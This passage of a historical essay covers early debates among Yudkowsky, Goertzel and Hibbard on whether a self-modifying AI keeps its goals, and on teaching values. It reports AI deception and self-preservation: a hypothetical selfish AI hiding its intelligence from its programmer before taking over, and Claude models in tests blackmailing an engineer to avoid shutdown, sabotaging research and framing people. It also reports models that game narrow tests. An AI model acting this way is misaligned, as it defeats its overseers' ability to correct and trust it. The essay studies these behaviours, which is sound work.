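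Yudkowsky objected to comparing a Friendly AI's self-modification to random drift, because the AI would understand philosophy and be trying to improve itself. He thought that if someone looked at the finished AI and saw only a complex dynamical system, its builders would have failed completely.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky each had a point, but neither settled whether an AI's goals would survive self-modification. Goertzel's comparison to chaos is a reason to distrust confident predictions, including predictions of drift, but chaotic systems can still have stable patterns. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January because the tilt of the Earth affects the seasons more than any storm does. Yudkowsky's argument is incomplete because a mind can make every choice deliberately and still drift. He needed to show that the forces restoring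 the AI's original goals were stronger than those changing them, and the AI's intelligence isn't enough to show that.

By 2026, many AIs were clever enough for the experiments Goertzel had in mind. But the Darwin Gödel Machine was not such an experiment, because the language model inside its agents stayed frozen while the rest of each agent changed.

Yudkowsky later accepted that most self-improving AIs would drift. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expected that an AI built by researchers with only a shallow understanding of it would make haphazard changes that improved it overall but might alter its values. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, which would then stay fixed forever. On this account, the Gandhi argument applies only after the drift Goertzel described.

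He wanted a guarantee that the AI would never make a change that might alter its values, even over a billion changes in a row. If errors could not be repaired, a 99% chance of getting through a billion independent changes would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could not establish a rate that low, which helps explain why he wanted proof.

### The part that looked easy

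*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divides Friendly AI into three tasks, and the first is to maintain a well-specified "abstract invariant" in an AI that modifies its own goal system. The invariant is whatever the AI keeps aiming at while it rewrites everything else. Yudkowsky called this task "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and thought the hard part was finding an invariant that wouldn't wipe out the human species. Eight months later, the same task made up two of the four problems on his list for a technical definition of Friendliness.

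He had some reason for optimism in 2004, because a design of this kind already existed on paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works like this:

1. The user chooses a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the utility function and whatever is known about its surroundings.
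3. A part of the program called the proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs, each paired with a possible new version of the code.
4. When the searcher finds a proof that the new version would score higher, the machine switches to it.

Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. In his later summary in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he stresses that its rewrites can be the best possible ones by the user's standard even when they destroy the proof searcher. As in the Gandhi argument, the machine judges each change by its current goals, but it removes the uncertainty by making only changes it has proved to be worthwhile by those goals.

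A Gödel machine must reject every change that it can't prove is an improvement, and for a complex program that may be nearly all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proofs and relies on test scores instead. A Gödel machine also accepts whatever goal the user gives it. If its utility function rewards only chess victories, it will make the changes that it can prove will help it win at chess. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Gödel machines in 2010 as toy systems, and hoped that researchers could extend them step by step to less idealised conditions.

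### Trusting a successor

One of the idealised conditions turned out to hide a serious obstacle. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a paper about "tiling agents", which build successors on the same pattern as themselves, as identical tiles cover a floor. An agent that insists on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does:

1. The agent acts only when it has proved, from a certain set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.
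2. The successor will be cleverer, so the agent can't work out in advance what it will do. All the agent knows is that the successor will have proved each of its actions to be good.
3. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove a general principle: if these axioms prove that an action is good, then the action is good.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. If a set of axioms like this can prove "if we can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P.
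5. So the agent can get the assurance it needs only for actions that it can prove to be good without the successor.

In the simplest case, P is the statement that 0 equals 1. Suppose the axioms prove that if "0 equals 1" is provable, then 0 equals 1. Since they also prove that 0 doesn't equal 1, they prove that "0 equals 1" can't be derived from them. The axioms would then prove their own consistency, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can do that.

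The agent can't justify the kind of reasoning it relies on all the time, even though it has found nothing wrong with its successor. A Gödel machine can face the same difficulty when the new version of its code would still make decisions by searching for proofs.

One way round this is to give the successor weaker axioms, and to give the parent an extra axiom that whatever the weaker ones prove is true. The successor's own successor then needs even weaker axioms. An agent that starts with a billion levels of trust can approve a chain of a billion successors, and the last one can't approve any. A billion might be plenty in practice, and a builder could start with more. But it is odd for a theory of self-improvement to make each generation trust less mathematics than its parent.

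Unlimited trust leads to a different failure. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button one day. It can press the button now or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will ensure the button gets pressed, the agent has no need to press it today. Every later version can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Löb's theorem applies only to agents that require proof. The AI described in CFAI reasoned with probabilities and would have accepted a successor it judged 99.9% likely to be right. The theorem became a problem for Yudkowsky when he raised his standard from high probability to proof. Better automated mathematicians would not solve this problem. They could help find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis if one exists, but Löb's theorem rules out the proof that the agent needs.

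Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made progress in 2016 by going back to probabilities. They described an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted and gradually improves its estimates. In the long run it trusts its later self. If it expects to be 90% confident of something after more computation, then on average it is already about 90% confident. This avoids Löb's obstacle, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. The later self is also the same algorithm with more time to compute, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would need to trust a different algorithm and verify that the new version still had the right goals.

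### Perfect and imperfect agents

In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues tested the Gandhi argument mathematically by comparing idealised agents that could change their own utility functions. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have at the time had a strong incentive to adopt one that was easy to satisfy, much as H59 found an easy way to score. The ability to self-modify did no harm to an agent that judged the future by its present utility function and correctly foresaw the effects of changing it. This result is close to what CFAI had argued, and it confirms the argument for an agent that never makes a mistake.

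Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak then asked in 2020 what happens when the agent is imperfect. They found that the ability to self-modify didn't make misalignment grow over time if it came from slightly wrong initial values or slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world. But if the agent sometimes chose an action slightly worse than the best one available, the damage could grow exponentially, because one of those choices might be a modification that made later choices worse. Every AI built so far makes imperfect choices, and this process is very nearly the one Goertzel had described in 2002.

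## Ben Goertzel's case for teaching values to a self-organising mind

Goertzel thought a self-modifying AI's goals might well drift, but he didn't think builders should wait for a proof that the goals would stay stable. He was building Novamente at the time, and he expected people to learn how to give a mind good values by raising one. He gave the fullest reply to SIAI of anyone trying to build an AGI, and he kept revising it for more than twenty years.

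### Novamente's goal system

Novamente stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. A node could represent a concept, a feeling or a goal, and nodes with more activation had more influence on the system's behaviour. The draft chapter in which Goertzel raised the problem of drift, posted in March 2002, describes a goal node called MaximizeFriendliness.

Novamente's design did not place the MaximizeFriendliness node above the other goals. Goertzel thought programmers could still get much the same effect as Yudkowsky's hierarchy by constantly feeding activation to the node and encouraging the system to form links that represent its other goals as subgoals of that one. For example, if Novamente had the goal of answering a user's questions, it would try to see answering them as part of being Friendly. Over time, its goals would come to resemble the diagrams in CFAI.

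The resemblance is limited because a goal in Novamente is a node in its own right, whereas a subgoal in CFAI is only a prediction. If Novamente discovers that answering a certain question would hurt somebody, the link to MaximizeFriendliness may weaken, but the goal of answering can remain active, and MaximizeFriendliness then has to outcompete it. This competition doesn't arise in CFAI.

The arrangement also depends on parameter settings, which an AI that can rewrite itself can change. Novamente started with the kind of separate drives that Yudkowsky had advised commercial projects to avoid.

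### Why Friendliness was in the wrong place

Two months later, in an essay called "Thoughts on AI Morality", Goertzel argued that Yudkowsky's hierarchy would not last even if somebody built it properly. His argument relies on the dual network, the combination of hierarchy and cross-connections that he expected to find in any mind:

1. In a dual network, concepts become more abstract towards the top. Control runs the same way, so the part of a mind that handles an abstract concept also tends to control the parts that handle more concrete versions of it.
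2. Values form part of this network. A few broad "basic" values sit near the top, and a mind derives more specific rules from them. Nearly all human cultures value human life, for example, but they derive very different rules about capital punishment and abortion.
3. Friendliness to humans is too concrete for the top, because it concerns one species. An AI might have "value life" as a basic value, and "value human life" would then be a derived rule, much as "value cows" is for people.
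4. The dual network is an attractor, meaning a form that complex systems tend to settle into wherever they start. An AI with a concrete value at the top will therefore rearrange its values as it modifies itself.
5. So builders should put abstract values at the top and teach the AI to be good to humans as a consequence of them.

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's design virtually guaranteed a total upheaval of the AI's values. He admitted that the dual network was only a hypothesis, which he had pieced together intuitively from several disciplines. He claimed only that his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments.

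Even if Goertzel's hypothesis is right, his conclusion offers people less protection than it seems to. His own example shows how much a broad value leaves open, since societies that all value human life disagree about when to take it. An AI could keep valuing life through a million modifications and still decide that the Earth would support more life without cities. A broad value may last longer than a narrow one partly because many different outcomes satisfy it, but for the same reason it protects any particular species less.

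Within days, Yudkowsky (2002) objected in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Categories run from general to specific, as when a dog is a kind of animal and a spaniel is a kind of dog. Goals are connected by what leads to what, so they can come in any order of generality. For example, someone might study economics, which is very abstract, to afford a particular house.

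He added that goals tend to centre on what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are neither very abstract nor very concrete. "Chair" is typical because people can picture a chair and know how to sit on it, but they can't picture furniture in general. Yudkowsky thought much of Friendliness was already at this level for humans, and that an AI might come to see it that way too. If it didn't, he thought keeping an abstract goal stable wouldn't be very hard, as long as the AI had known links between the goal and concrete things and kept getting feedback about it, even from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

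The distinction between categories and causes is correct, but it doesn't refute Goertzel, who claimed that control and abstraction are correlated in real minds. A researcher could test that claim with several copies of a self-modifying AI that differ only in how abstract their top goal is. Goertzel would expect the copies with the most abstract goals to have kept them best after many rounds of modification. Yudkowsky would expect abstraction to matter little if each goal had good links to concrete cases.

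The researcher would have to compare the copies' decisions in a fixed set of situations, because an AI can keep the words of a goal but change what it means by them. The situations would also have to be equally demanding for each goal. If almost any behaviour counts as "creating new patterns", a copy with that goal will pass every time.

### Wired pleasure and taught compassion

Goertzel's method for giving Novamente its values combined programming and teaching. The system had a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in a brain, and its simplest goal was to keep that node satisfied. Keeping it satisfied over the long term would require many subgoals, most with no obvious connection to pleasure.

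Goertzel divided the values he wanted Novamente to have into Easy and Hard ones. The Easy values included creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of patterns and preserving old patterns that had proved useful. A program can measure these mathematically, so he could wire the PleasureNode to respond to them from the beginning. The Hard values included preserving life and making other living or intelligent beings happy. He couldn't wire those in, because a newly started Novamente would have no concept of life or happiness.

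If programmers waited until Novamente had its own concept of human happiness, it would probably be an extremely complex mind by then, with the concept spread across a huge number of nodes. They would struggle to find the concept and might distort it if they attached pleasure to it. Goertzel also expected the system to undo this sort of tinkering as it modified itself.

So he proposed to train the Hard values. Teachers would directly raise the PleasureNode's activation when the system was with happy people or other living things. The system would need good enough sight and hearing to notice that someone was happy. Without them, Goertzel warned, it might reach superhuman intelligence devoted to mathematics or weather data and never learn to recognise human happiness.

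A member of the AGI list argued that builders should not release an AGI until they have worked out how to wire in any value they consider critical. He suggested built-in help with recognising a few important early examples of life and happiness, from which the AI could generalise. Goertzel was willing to go ahead with less assurance. He guessed that the Easy values would probably survive drastic self-modification, and that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer".

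Goertzel's estimate is frank, but it means that human safety depends almost entirely on the values he was least confident about. The Easy values are easy because they don't involve people, and an AI that valued only new and diverse patterns might find plenty of them in a world without humans. He regarded compassion as the key to having AGIs treat humans well, and it was on the Hard list.

### Experiment first or theory first

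Goertzel ended the essay by saying that definite claims about the right route to a moral AGI should wait for experiments on AIs of limited intelligence, like the chimpanzee-level ones he mentioned on SL4 that month. Yudkowsky wanted the theory first, because a hard takeoff might leave no time to learn from experiments.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this on the AGI list in 2003. Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel as believing that an informal theory of AI morality was enough to start with, since the programmers would learn the rest as they went. Goertzel said the summary was almost right but made him sound too certain. He was open to discovering that a systematic theory was necessary, and he expected to find out by working with AGIs. Yudkowsky replied that someone without a theory can't tell whether he needs one, because some mistakes produce no surprising results until it is too late.

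He gave the example of a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs can improve only at a steady pace. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its interest. While the AI is weak, this is true, so it behaves well and the programmer's theory seems correct. Eventually, the AI realises that it would gain more by converting people into computer hardware than by trading with them. By then, it also knows what the programmer expects to see, so it describes a pleasant future of trade between humans and AIs and conceals how intelligent it has become. It offers to design a profitable new antibiotic if it can experiment with proteins, and a year later it has turned the solar system into computers.

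Yudkowsky thought the last step would take much less than a year. He chose the longer period because Goertzel disagreed with him about speed, and he wanted the example to work on Goertzel's assumptions.

A slow rise would only partly solve the problem, because the AI's good behaviour is equally misleading whether it lasts a week or ten years. But it would give the programmer a long series of AIs that were clever enough to try deception and not clever enough to do it well. Somebody would probably catch one of them in a clumsy lie and start to doubt the theory. In a rise that took days, the first AI to attempt a lie might already be good at it. Experimenting first is therefore a reasonable plan if there are many stages between harmless and uncontrollable and people stop to examine each one, but a very bad plan if there are no stages in between.

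Goertzel complained that nothing Yudkowsky had published gave even a rough probability for this kind of disaster, or showed that morality had no real chance of turning out right by accident. Yudkowsky agreed that he hadn't published such an argument. He said the conclusion came from a body of theory too large to write down, and that Goertzel would have to decide how much weight to give it.

Yudkowsky proposed AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, as a test. He argued that if Goertzel's teaching strategy would lead AIXI to wipe out humanity, and Goertzel couldn't see why, Goertzel should admit that he wasn't ready to build an AI smarter than people. Goertzel answered that he was typing between other jobs and had to leave for a funding meeting. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in a spare moment was little guide to what his team would notice in Novamente, which they had studied for years. Yudkowsky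 replied that being too busy to think about a danger doesn't reduce it. He was right, but his test was less decisive than he suggested, since a teaching method can fail on AIXI because of some feature that Novamente lacks.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel worked with SIAI for a while without changing his mind. In 2008 SIAI and his company jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that grew out of Novamente's code, and he became SIAI's director of research. The arrangement ended when SIAI decided OpenCog no longer fitted its aims. By 2010 people influenced by SIAI were writing to him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody.

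He responded with the essay on what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do this in the worst case. The text, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, also published, breaks the argument that he had reconstructed for SIAI into four premises and answers each:

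| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Human values have kept changing and already take many forms, so they are probably robust |
| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could not stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level will be somewhat gradual |
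| A hard takeoff without a provably Friendly design would very probably lead to an AGI that disregards humans | Nobody knows the probability, and experiments with early AGIs will show what it depends on |

Goertzel's answer about fragile values conflicts with what he had written in 2002. He pointed out then that human morals vary enormously despite our shared biology, and called it "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AGI's morals not to be very different from human ones. In 2010 he treated the same variety as a sign that human values are robust. Those values have survived many changes of culture, but human bodies and brains stayed much the same throughout, and an AGI wouldn't have a human body or brain.

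Goertzel's argument was stronger when he distinguished between showing that something terrible is possible and showing that it is likely. He also thought delay would do harm, because advanced AGI could cure diseases that were killing people. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. People would then develop a theory from the results and decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to prevent dangerous technologies from appearing too soon. The plan allowed people to stop only if the evidence came before the danger.

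Robin Hanson, an economist who had long debated these questions with Yudkowsky, responded in Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He shared Goertzel's doubts that one machine in a basement would suddenly take off, and that anyone could constrain such a machine with a provably friendly design. But he thought it inevitable that competition would eventually produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. He found this acceptable, if not ideal, because our own values differ from our ancestors'. A slow takeoff is therefore not enough to justify Goertzel's optimism, since values can also change slowly.

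### Stupid goals

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about a machine that is far more capable than people and has the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, saw no reason why the machine would give up this goal. Goertzel called the goal stupid and doubted that such a machine could exist.

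Goertzel argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real mind will do much of its work through processes not guided by its goals. Those processes interact with the world and may gradually change the mind's goals. He expected a highly intelligent system that could revise its top goals based on experience to drift away from a goal involving Mickey Mouse. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and said SIAI had none for the opposite view either.

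The process he described could equally carry a mind away from good goals. It is reassuring only if it wears away stupid goals much faster than compassionate ones. Goertzel's explanation was that tiling the universe with cartoon mice is "out of sync with the Cosmos", but this doesn't explain why that goal would wear away faster than compassion.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel thought the words "in principle" made the thesis uninteresting. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the actual world a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He doubted, for instance, that a superintelligence would stay devoted to calculating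 the digits of pi. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that some intelligent humans happily spend their lives on pi, and that the work leads them into statistics, proofs and the design of supercomputers.

The two theses are compatible, because one is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist and the other is about which ones people will get. The second matters more to someone building an AI. But Goertzel claims only that intelligence and goals are correlated, and a correlation could favour goals that are bad for humans.

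Goertzel also doubted that AIs would develop convergent subgoals unless they competed and the fittest survived. Muehlhauser replied, much as CFAI had argued, that the ability to plan was enough to produce them. In response, Goertzel mainly doubted that a superhuman mind would be optimising anything humans could recognise.

Goertzel concluded that both sides' arguments were far weaker than their intuitions. He felt strongly that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could defend by argument only the claim that it might. He noticed that this favoured his side in practice, because a rough intuition is usually enough to start a project but rarely enough to stop someone else's.

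### Nine proposals

In the same year, Goertzel and Pitt turned the idea of raising an AGI into a programme, using OpenCog as their main example. They offered nine ways to improve the odds:

1. Give the AGI all the faculties that people use in ethical judgement, including empathy, habit and memory of similar cases as well as reasoning.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
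3. Give it a stable goal system dominated by a hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", their term for the network of people, computers and stored information.
6. Help people with opposed views reach a consensus that could guide its goals.
7. Create a community of AGIs that can correct one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
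9. Develop AGI sooner, not later.

The teaching would resemble a good upbringing. In a shared game world, human players would instruct OpenCog's characters, and the characters would watch how the players rewarded and scolded each other. A character would learn to share before anyone explained justice to it. The teachers would have to follow their own rules, or the AGI's memories of their behaviour would conflict with what they had told it.

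The recommendation about goals brought Goertzel much closer to Yudkowsky. Ten years earlier he had modelled Novamente's motivation loosely on the brain. Now he and Pitt thought builders should be most willing to depart from the human model when designing motivation, because people are so often unethical and power tends to make them worse. They wanted the AGI to derive its subgoals from explicit top goals. One of these would be to understand the others better, which resembles Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should treat its description of Friendliness as a guess.

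They still differed in wanting explicit goals to govern a significant share of the AGI's activity, but not all of it. They also wanted to embed each goal in a network of related concepts, so that the network would keep much the same influence if the goal disappeared. Their working system was still far from the plan. OpenCog's game characters sought energy, certainty and company, and nobody had chosen those drives to make them friendly.

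Goertzel also still favoured broad values. Goertzel and Pitt report that in 2006 he interpreted Friendliness as promoting joy and growth while respecting people's freedom to choose. This is more abstract than "be good to humans", in line with his 2002 essay, but adds an explicit mention of human choice.

Several of the proposals depend on a gradual takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI with a built-in desire to consult others before modifying itself, which they noted was almost the opposite of confining it in a sealed environment. They accepted that a community of AGIs would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest and changed its ethics at the same time.

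They argued for starting early because the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, leaving more time for ethics to keep up. That argument depends on early work staying on early computers, but OpenCog's code was open to everyone, so less careful people could use anything it achieved when faster machines arrived.

### Mind children

Goertzel repeated much of this case in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* in October 2025, just after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. He said Yudkowsky had also shown him a programming language that Yudkowsky was developing to build an AGI himself.

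Goertzel gave more weight than he had in 2010 to the objection that nobody will pick a mind at random. He argued that people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans, so calculations about random minds are irrelevant. He is right about that, but Yudkowsky's older argument about selection concerns minds that people have shaped to score well.

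Goertzel also argued that intelligence and values go together in practice. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most mammals do. But mammals also care for their young, which is a separate reason for natural selection to have favoured compassion, so the comparison doesn't show that intelligence made them more compassionate.

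His newest evidence came from large language models. Developers can meaningfully influence how these models behave through training, and he took this as a hint that an AI can learn values. He was cautious about this evidence, since he thought language models lacked the architecture for human-level AGI, and his own team was building a different kind of system called Hyperon. Still, language models are the closest thing so far to the experimental subjects he asked for in 2002.

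### Teaching values to current models

The most direct test of his hint comes from Anthropic. Its older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

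| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

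The examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, although each showed an AI refusing a temptation much like those in the tests. They worked far better when the AI explained its reasons. The advice was the most efficient training and the least similar to the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

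They also tried teaching values before teaching conversation, by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail.

Goertzel wanted to teach an AI general values from which it could derive specific rules, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI to learn the reasons behind its programmers' judgements. Both would have expected a list of approved actions to work badly, and these results support them on that point. The results don't support either position on the dual network, because the constitution contains both broad principles and concrete guidance, and nobody compared the effects of the two.

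Kutasov and colleagues also offer a little evidence on whether taught values last. They put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The versions that had been taught the constitution behaved better at the start and throughout the training. This is encouraging for teaching values early, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier lessons. The changes an AI makes to itself to become more intelligent might not reinforce the values it was taught.

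The models also seemed to have learned some lessons as facts about a character called Claude. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A mind can know its teacher's values thoroughly without holding them, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the selfish AI in 2003.

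Training on cases that resembled the tests could also make a model seem better behaved than it was. It improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, who had found that some lessons carried over unusually well and others didn't. But it suggests that finding lessons that carry over well had not become routine, even for a company with thousands of times more computing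 power than Goertzel had in 2002.

Goertzel's method also requires teachers who can tell what their pupil has learned. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its output may see less of how it thinks. Lindsey's team was therefore working on ways to examine the model's internal activity directly, much as Yudkowsky had wanted to do with his flight recorder.

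## Bill Hibbard's case for values learned by reinforcement

Goertzel planned to reward Novamente by hand when it was among happy people. Hibbard wanted to make human happiness the machine's built-in reward, and he expected the machine to learn the rest of its morality from that reward.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Nobody shows it the right action. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the program also has to work out which actions deserve the credit. A program that plans ahead adds up the rewards it expects and counts later ones a little less:

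value of an action = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1.

### Human happiness as the reward

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's laws because any law is ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn because some things feel good to them and others feel bad. He therefore proposed giving machines emotions, in two stages:

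1. Build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewards those machines and human unhappiness punishes them.

The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and would treat the predictions as values too.

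Hibbard saw that average happiness was a flawed goal because the average can rise when an unhappy person dies. If nine people rate their happiness at 8 and a tenth rates it at 2, the tenth person's death raises the average from 7.4 to 8. He wanted the machine to resemble a mother who values each child and concentrates on whichever one needs help. He also wanted it to have no values that served its own interests, because people wouldn't understand its thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs. Under his proposal, governments would require such values, as they require safety standards for cars.

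### The critique of May 2003

Hibbard made four complaints about the SIAI Guidelines and CFAI, and Yudkowsky answered them all the next day.

Hibbard's first objection was that SIAI neglected politics. CFAI had argued that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the owners, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. The owners would choose their own values, which were profit for a company and political or military power for a government. He argued that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone else.

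Yudkowsky thought there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair set, and he found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something so small. He thought anyone with less understanding would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they had in mind. He also thought Hibbard assumed that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard replied that officials already did this for nuclear power stations, and that he had never claimed it would be simple.

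Yudkowsky's answer assumes that people with the skill to give an AI the goals they intend will also have good intentions, and he gave little reason to believe that. Politics would still be needed, because it matters who chooses an AI's goals, and somebody has to stop people from building one if they can't control what its goals will be.

Hibbard's objection to the undefined words "valid", "good" and "mistaken" was also partly political, because a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky called CFAI "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations the AI knows how to do. But he had never meant the Guidelines to bind unwilling programmers, and he saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on somebody who opposed it.

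Hibbard's third complaint was about CFAI's fullest definition of Friendliness. To apply it, an AI would have to separate human minds into layers, from what everybody shares down to individual personality, and work out an ideal altruism from the more general layers. Hibbard objected that only a superintelligence could do this, and that CFAI left the programmers to decide what would guide the AI's learning until then. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI shouldn't be acting in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer told it. He agreed that the theory wouldn't be complete until it specified how to teach the AI.

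Finally, Hibbard thought CFAI had the wrong model of intelligence because it started from Bayesian reasoning, whereas he held that reasoning grows out of learning. In his account, brains first learned from rewards and later evolved the ability to simulate the world because this helped them work out which actions had led to the rewards. Yudkowsky said that reinforcement emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and cited the part of CFAI where an AI stops valuing a subgoal that keeps failing. Hibbard answered that this was one Bayesian way to get reinforcement and didn't show where reinforcement comes from. Both claims can be true, since Hibbard was describing the order in which brains evolved and Yudkowsky was describing which theory can be derived from the other, but neither claim shows what an AI will value.

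### Where values come from

Durant Schoon, a list member, defended SIAI's approach by arguing that an AI that understands why it has its values can reconstruct them if something damages them. Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. To judge that a value is good, the AI must already have some standard, and SIAI had left that standard vague. He was right about this, and CFAI had admitted as much when it said it had no argument that would persuade a mind with no preferences.

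Hibbard expected simple values to grow into rich ones, as a baby's liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into love for its mother. Schoon asked why this would happen in an AI, and why it would happen in the right way. Hibbard answered that the growth was just the creation of subgoals, and that judging what was "right" again required basic values. This explains how new values could form, but not why they would resemble a child's love. A baby has many other inherited drives that shape what it learns, while the AI would have only those its builders gave it.

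### One enforceable regulation

Late in May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met the challenge.

The draft Hibbard sent on 29 May would require any learning machine that could do N or more calculations a second to start out with a single reward, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train the part that recognises happiness. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, with exemptions for harmless uses.

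Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce the rule. The strict one gave a government project a monopoly, as the Manhattan Project had on nuclear weapons. The looser one also licensed private projects, with inspectors working inside the design teams. Powerful chips would detect when they were running together in large clusters, and would stop unless they had an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, because an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them quarrel. He also listed developments that could defeat the plan, such as somebody building a machine with human-level intelligence that needs only 10^11 operations per second.

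This met more of the challenge than Yudkowsky had expected from anyone. The rule applied to anything that learns, so it would have covered the large neural networks that Leitl's rules missed. The number is out of date, since a single high-end AI chip of 2026 exceeds it.

Yudkowsky objected to the value that the rule made compulsory. His objection matters because requiring every project to use the same value is useful only if that value is right. Otherwise, the law spreads the mistake to everybody. Inspecting large projects could be useful even if nobody yet knows which values are safe.

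In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard argued that societies had been moving towards equality while people had roughly equal intelligence, and that machines could reverse this trend. Although people can't choose the competitive motives they evolved with, they can decide which motives to give a machine.

### Drugs and mannequins

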